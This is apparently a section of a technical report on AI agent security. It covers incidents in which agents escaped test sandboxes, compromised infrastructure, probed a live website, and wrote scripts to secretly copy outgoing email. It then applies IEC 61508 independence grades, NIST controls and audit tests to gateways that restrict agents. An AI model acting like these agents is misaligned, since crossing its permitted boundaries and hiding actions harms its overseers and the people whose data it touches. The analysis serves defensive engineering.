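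Reuters reports that after its own incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones briefly, then resumed external testing once it had new safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company also introduced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic had already promised more rigorous checks of its vendors. These checks would address the main weakness in its arrangement with Irregular if they include testing the network from inside the environment. Anthropic also planned an outside review by METR, with access to all the transcripts.

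Irregular paused the affected tests and added safeguards to its environment, according to OpenAI, and is writing a paper on how to run such tests securely. OpenAI planned to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions. Putting these terms in writing would make it harder for either side to assume that the other had closed a connection.

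The evidence that these changes work is weak. OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which software checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring in hindsight, specifically to recognise the behaviour in this incident. The result is like showing that a revised gateway policy blocks the call that prompted the revision, which doesn't show that it would block a different dangerous call.

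OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. If this holds in other tests, agents run this way would try to cross the boundary far less often. But the software and instructions are part of the agent configuration, so the result is not evidence that the boundary itself has become stronger.

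Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise that has no permitted solution. The exercise should help show which models will leave the test environment when the boundary is open, but Anthropic still has to test whether models can get past the boundary in the first place.

In October, agents run by the research firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI, according to a second-hand account in AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's November 18 disclosure that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so the episode can't show whether a boundary would have stopped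 the copying.

### The cases compared

The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts, and "not stated" means that those accounts do not answer the question.

| Case | Who configured the agent or test | Who configured the boundary | Who had checked it | What failed | Would separate administration have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | Anthropic wrote the prompt | Irregular ran the environment | Not stated; neither company found the open connection | A network setting, and a belief that both companies shared | Largely in place already; a test from inside the environment would have helped more |
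| OpenAI's and Meta's tests at Irregular | Not stated | Irregular | Not stated | The same environment was open to the internet | Unclear without knowing who wrote the instructions |
| Google's tests at Irregular | Not stated | Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | The record does not answer |
| AISI's tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models | AISI ran the test; the developers supplied the models | AISI | Not stated | AISI allowed internet access, and apparently nothing enforced the limits on its use | Probably not, unless a gateway had enforced those limits |
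| OpenAI's agents leaving the sandbox | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI; team not stated | Unknown flaws in the package service | No; a different second barrier might have |
| OpenAI's response to early warnings | OpenAI | OpenAI | On-call responders; team not stated | Staff let a run continue, and information did not reach the leaders | Possibly, if the separate owner had the information and could stop the tests |

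The few disclosed incidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic's six affected runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but this is not a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because most of those runs may never have tested the boundary. Where the connection was open, the boundary offered no protection, so its PFD was effectively 1.

The number of known cases also depends on whether companies searched their records and whether anyone asked them about incidents. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and Google confirmed its incidents after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Companies whose boundaries held had no break-in to disclose. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures show that more than two developers had the problem,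 but they can't show how often boundaries fail or whether separately administered ones fail less often.

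## Degrees of separation and how to test a claim of independence

The disclosed incidents are too few to show how much protection separate administration adds, so a company has to judge its own arrangement and test that judgement. IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, is a useful starting point because it divides independence into grades.

### How IEC 61508 grades independence

The grades apply to functional safety assessments, which IEC 61511 also requires. An independent person takes no part in the work being assessed and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from every department that does the work. An independent organisation also has its own management and resources.

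The required grade rises with the safety integrity level (SIL). Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, from a maker of industrial control systems, quotes the table in the 2010 edition, which amounts to this:

| Integrity level | Minimum grade of assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person or independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department or independent organisation |
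| SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

Where the table gives two grades, the higher one is more appropriate if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the design is unusually complex or new. The table covers the design and construction of the safety system. For most other phases, including hazard analysis and operation, the grade rises with the severity of the possible harm, from minor injury to very many deaths.

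The database gateway's claimed risk reduction factor of 100 is within SIL 1, so one independent person could assess it. If a new model raised the factor the company needs to 300, the gateway would have to meet SIL 2. An independent department would then be the better choice of assessor, because few companies have much experience with agents.

An independent organisation can be part of the same company, according to a note in the standard cited by Omron, which makes automation equipment. A company with a skilled internal organisation under separate management may be able to use it, while another may have to look outside even for an independent person. Intertek (2026), a certification company, also stresses that independence is "not fixed". It offers to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above, so it has a commercial interest in how companies read the clause.

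All these grades concern assessors. One table title in IEC's published contents list refers to "those carrying out functional safety assessment". The grades don't limit who may write a safety program, so a company could hire an independent organisation to assess a gateway whose policy the agent team wrote. The assessor might discover that "customers_copy" holds live data, but the agent team would still write later rules from its own beliefs. A scale for gateways therefore has to cover authors and administrators as well as assessors.

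### Five degrees of separation for a gateway

The scale below extends the idea behind the assessor grades by analogy and does not appear in any standard. The factors in its last column are judgements, not measurements.

| Arrangement | What can still defeat both the agent configuration and the gateway | Defensible risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| One person writes and administers both | Any mistaken belief, slip or shortcut of that person | 1 (no credit) |
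| One team does both, and a colleague reviews the policy | The team's shared beliefs, its deadlines and its access to the gateway | 2 |
| Separate people write the policy, but the agent team shares their access or pipeline | Errors in shared inventories, and agent-team changes that weaken enforcement | 5 |
| Separate people write the policy, and the agent team cannot change the gateway | Errors in shared inventories, specifications or coding assistants' drafts | 10 |
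| An outside organisation also administers or verifies the gateway | False information that the company gives the outsider | 10, or more with evidence |

The risk reduction factors draw on the levels of dependence that Swain and Guttmann proposed for human tasks. They are calculated on the pessimistic assumptions that mistakes in the agent configuration cause every forbidden attempt and that the gateway fails on one attempt in a hundred for other reasons. If one person writes both the agent configuration and the gateway policy, dependence may be complete, in which case the gateway does not reduce the risk. If one team writes both, dependence is likely to be high, so the policy repeats half of the mistakes and the factor is about 2. If separate authors write them, dependence should be low, so the policy repeats one mistake in twenty.

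Shared access takes away much of the benefit of separate authors. Suppose the agent team runs the pipeline, and one forbidden attempt in ten happens while a slip in the pipeline has left the gateway in log-only mode. The gateway stops an attempt only if the policy doesn't repeat the mistake, enforcement is on and nothing else fails. If these are unrelated, the chance is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.85

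The gateway lets through the other 15%, a reduction by a factor of about 6.5. The table rounds this down to 5 because nobody has measured these shares.

If enforcement is always on, the same calculation gives a factor of 17 for separate authors. The table stops at 10 because IEC 61511 allows no higher factor for an ordinary control system, and few gateways have better supporting evidence than such a system.

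To claim a factor of more than 10, a company needs evidence about its own gateway. If the gateway refuses 29 independent forbidden calls in a row, the company can be 95% confident that the factor is at least 10. For a factor of 100, it needs 299 refusals in a row. A computer can send 299 calls in seconds, but they must resemble the attempts that the agent makes, and someone other than the policy's author should choose them. Trying to delete the same database 299 times counts as only one test. The company also needs change and testing procedures like those IEC 61511 requires for a safety system, or the results may not hold for long.

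The scale underrates a team that can show what causes its agent's forbidden attempts. If good records show that configuration mistakes cause only a fifth of them, a single team with high dependence reaches a factor of about 9, before any deduction for its access to the gateway. The records would have to cover enough attempts to support that share, which is hard with only two attempts a year.

A company should place its gateway on the scale by what people do in practice. In the "archive" case, a platform team held the only login but entered the rule that the agent team had asked for, so the gateway belongs with those that one team runs. If the agent can change the gateway, the arrangement deserves no credit as independent, because the agent could then make the gateway fail and attempt a forbidden action in the same task.

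Hiring an outside organisation doesn't automatically put a gateway in the last row either. Irregular was outside Anthropic, but neither company noticed the test network's open connection. An outsider adds most when it checks facts for itself, for example by trying the connection or asking the finance department what a schema contains.

### What current guidance requires

None of the guidance described here requires different people to administer an agent and its gateway, but some of it gives a company a way to adopt that rule and have an auditor enforce it.

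The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers separation of duties in control AC-5 of SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. According to the text reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access rights that support the separation. NIST includes the control in its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems.

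The organisation decides which duties must be separated. If it lists "configuring the agent" and "writing the gateway policy", it has to keep them apart, but it can also comply without listing either. NIST says the aim is to prevent abuse of privileges and malicious acts by one person acting alone, which fits the case of a dishonest administrator better than that of an honest team with a false belief.

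Under NIST's AC-5, the people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions, so whoever edits the gateway policy should not control the gateway's logs. According to Open Security Architecture's copy of the control, separation-of-duties violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider those systems together. The agent platform and the gateway often have separate lists of accounts, and someone who checks each list alone would not notice an engineer who appears on both.

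Control CM-3 covers the approval of changes. An organisation decides which kinds of change to control, reviews each proposed change, considering its effect on security, and records the decision. The reviewer may belong to the team that proposed the change.

CM-5 restricts who can make changes, and it also applies to low-impact systems. According to the text at Open Security Architecture, organisations must define, document, approve and enforce physical and logical restrictions, and let only qualified and authorised people start a change. The guidance lists workflow automation among the things to restrict, which would cover the pipeline that installs the database agent's gateway policy. But if the company authorises the agent team to use that pipeline, the team's access complies with CM-5.

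CM-5(4), an optional extension in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, comes closer. It requires two qualified people to approve and implement each change to the parts of the system that the organisation selects. Organisations should also consider rotating the task to make collusion harder. However, both people could still come from the agent team. They also check that a change correctly implements what someone approved, so they could correctly install the mistaken rule for the "archive" schema.

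In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends "separation of duties" between agents with roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". One team could still configure all three agents and write the rules that govern them.

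The agencies do ask for several things that support a claim of independence. Agents should not be able to modify their own privileges, override their constraints or write to the logs. A central service should decide on each request as it arrives. Companies should have outsiders regularly review privileged parts of the system, and should assess how well agents can get past their safeguards.

The agencies want "system designers or operators", rather than the agent, to be responsible for deciding when an agent needs human approval. This separates the agent from the decision, but the people who designed the agent may still make it. The guide also suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. If these agents run on the same model and read the same inventory, they may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent agents.

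NIST is also working specifically on agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to identify agents, limit their rights and record their actions. It also asked whether authorisation policies could update dynamically when an agent gains new tools, but not who should write or administer those policies. Who does so matters a good deal if a new tool can change the policy automatically.

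*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles, informed by more than 600 responses, that NIST published in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, making access decisions deterministic, and recording actions in a log that the agent cannot alter. As summarized there, the first of these separates the agent from its policy, so one team could write both the agent's instructions and the policy and still follow the principle. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle.

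NIST may publish more specific advice. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI, which US federal agencies now call "super intelligence". In October 2026, NIST still listed the versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. An earlier outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), gave 2027 as the planned completion date for the series. NIST could settle the matter by naming agent configuration and gateway policy in those versions as duties to separate under AC-5. Until then, a company can add both to its own list of duties to separate.

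### Five tests of the claim

An auditor can test whether the separation exists in practice. The auditor should belong to neither the agent team nor the policy owner's team.

| Test | What the auditor does | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised change | Uses an agent engineer's account, and then the agent's own identity, to try to relax the rules for a decoy database | A change takes effect without the policy owner's approval |
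| Real objections | Reads 30 recent requests to relax the policy and looks for questions, refusals and independent checks | The policy owner relied on the agent team for every fact |
| Planted faults | Submits harmful edits for normal review, with a block that stops any that pass | Reviewers miss too many to support the claimed factor |
| Shared assumptions | Lists the facts on which both texts depend and traces each to its source | A shared assumption is false and would let a forbidden action through |
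| Exemptions | Lists every exemption and repeats calls that expired ones used to allow | An exemption has no end date, or still works after it |

To test the unauthorised change, the auditor should first trace who has administrative access, then try every route the agent team might have, including routes other than editing the policy text. The decoy database is empty, but someone must be ready to restore the settings if the change succeeds. Testing with the agent's own identity requires more than trying its login, so the auditor can also give the agent a task that the gateway blocks, on a test copy of the system, and watch whether it tries to change the policy.

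If any attempt succeeds, the claim that the agent team cannot change the gateway is false. The company may still have separate authors, so the claim falls to a factor of 5 on the scale above, or to nothing if the agent itself succeeded. If every attempt fails, the auditor knows only that those routes were closed on that day. The auditor should also check who received an alert, because if only the agent team did, a real attempt might pass without anyone else noticing.

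The search for real objections has to include requests that the policy owner rejected or the agent team withdrew, because a sample of only approved changes would leave out the objections that worked. Finding no objections in 30 requests is weak evidence against independence, since the true rate of objections could still be nearly 10%, and a good agent team may send few bad requests.

What the policy owner knew when approving a request is more informative. If the owner messaged the sales department, looked at the contents of a database or narrowed the proposed rule, that suggests separate judgement. If the owner only read the agent team's description, the agent team in effect wrote the policy, however many people approved it.

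The planted faults should be of several kinds, because reviewers are likely to find some much more easily than others. Suppose the auditor submits ten typing errors, ten rules that are too broad and ten requests that rest on a false statement about the data, and the reviewers catch ten, eight and two. They have caught two-thirds of the faults overall, but they missed eight of the ten false statements, and the reason for having a separate author is to guard against false beliefs shared with the agent team.

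That result gives a rough estimate of the factor. If such beliefs cause a fifth of the forbidden attempts and reviewers let 80% of them into the policy, the gateway's factor is about 6. To support a factor of 10, the reviewers would have to catch at least 55%. Ten planted requests give only an approximate rate, but even allowing for chance, reviewers who miss eight of ten probably miss about half or more.

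Both managers need to agree to this test in advance, because it puts false statements in requests that appear to come from colleagues. The reviewers should know that planted requests will arrive during the year, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, which is good for the company, but their catch rate may fall below the measured rate once the tests stop.

Agreement between the agent's instructions and the gateway policy doesn't show that they are right, so the auditor has to trace each shared assumption to its origin. If both texts treat the orders database as live because the sales department confirmed it to each team separately, their agreement is reassuring. But both may treat "customers_copy" as disposable because each author read the same two-year-old file, which is a reason to ask the sales department. A coding assistant can help list the assumptions, but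 it should not judge them if it reads the same files.

If a false assumption would let the agent delete production data, the claim of independence fails for that loss. Several unverified assumptions that happen to be true don't defeat the claim, but they make the claimed factor hard to justify, because the next one may be false.

The check on exemptions is the easiest to automate. The auditor also needs to see how often people have extended each exemption, and whether the agent team can renew its own exemptions.

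### What separation costs

People who don't know an agent well may write worse rules for it. A policy owner who has never used the "restore" tool could misunderstand it in the same way the agent team did, or make mistakes the agent team would not. A company can use the formula for shared errors to estimate whether separate administration is worth this risk.

| Policy author | Demands where the policy repeats the error | Failures on other demands | Risk reduction factor |
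|---|---|---|---|
| Agent team | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| Separate author | 2% | 5% | 14 |
| Agent team, with few shared errors | 1% | 1% | 50 |
| Separate author, with few shared errors | 0.2% | 5% | 19 |

In the first pair, the separate author makes five times as many ordinary mistakes and still gives better protection. The advantage would disappear if those mistakes reached about 9%. In the second pair, the agent team shared few errors with its policy, so replacing it weakens protection. The figures are invented, but they show that the objection is sometimes right. A company can reduce the problem by having the agent team explain the tools and list the calls that must work, while the policy owner decides what the gateway must refuse.

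Delay is a more practical difficulty. If approval takes a week, an engineer with a deadline may give the agent a personal database password and bypass the gateway. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that giving agents personal or company credentials is already common, and that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working. It also reports broad agreement that in consumer products the secure path has to be the easy one, which is probably true for engineers as well.

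Part of the remedy is quick approval. The policy owner can promise an answer within one working day and keep a deputy available. The company should also prevent the workaround by blocking direct connections from the agent's server to the database. If neither is possible, one team that honestly claims a 2 may be safer than a nominally separate gateway that the agent often bypasses.

Reviewers who are far from the work may also approve requests out of habit. NIST describes a similar problem with agents that ask for permission so often that they train users to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers have exploited the same tendency by sending people login prompts until they accept one. A policy owner who receives forty routine requests a week could easily fall into this habit, and has less reason to worry about a bad approval than someone who would lose data because of it.

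The best reviewer is often the person who would suffer the loss. A finance manager can't check the syntax of a gateway rule, but does know whether anyone needs last year's invoices. The company can also send that manager fewer requests by including only those that relax protection of the finance department's data. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce fatigue among users, and a policy owner could similarly approve a whole migration job once instead of approving every step. The company can use the test with planted faults to check whether people read the larger request carefully.

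### Substitutes for a second team

A small firm may have only one engineer to run both the agent and the gateway, so telling it to create a second team doesn't help. According to the note Omron cites, IEC 61508 addresses this problem for assessors, but an outside assessor who visits once a year can't approve rules between visits. The firm has other ways to reduce the risk, and some of them work better than adding a second author.

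Restricting the permissions of the agent's database login limits what the agent can delete. The six agencies recommend giving agents the minimum privileges for their task and using agents only for low-risk work that isn't sensitive. However, if the engineer chooses which databases the agent may delete, "customers_copy" will be on the list. A better rule is that the agent may delete only databases it created. The database can check this from its own records, without relying on anyone's belief about what a name means.

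Under that rule, both "customers_copy" and the "archive" schema are safe if people created them and the agent has its own identity. A person has to delete older test databases by hand, which is a little extra work. If the restriction stopped nine in ten of the database agent's forbidden attempts, two attempts a year would lead to 0.2 losses a year, even if the gateway stopped none.

The gateway can have a few rules that the engineer can't relax alone. One rule could block the deletion of any database that somebody other than the agent has changed in the last 30 days. This would protect "customers_copy", which the sales department updates regularly, but not last year's invoices, which nobody changes. For the invoices, the gateway could rename the database and delete it only after 30 days, so that the firm can recover the data if somebody misses it. The firm would still need a backup for records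 that people consult only once a year.

Fixed rules only help if they stay fixed, so the firm's owner could keep the gateway's administrator password and enter it when the engineer asks for a change. The owner doesn't need to understand the policy language to ask what the agent could delete after the change and who uses that data. If the engineer also administers the database, the owner has to hold the database administrator password too, because otherwise the engineer can undo both safeguards.

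An outside consultant could run the five tests in a few days and ask each department which data it can't do without. Two small firms could also review each other's policies, if they are willing to share them. Outside reviews are a good way to find false beliefs, but a false belief can do harm until the next review, so reviews work best alongside narrower permissions that limit the damage.

Even if the firm adopts all of these measures, its engineer still writes both the agent's instructions and most of the gateway policy, so the firm should not claim that the gateway is independent. It can claim credit for the database's restriction on what the agent may delete, if the owner controls that restriction and someone has tested it. The gateway will still stop some of the agent's mistakes, and the firm can treat that as a bonus outside the calculation.
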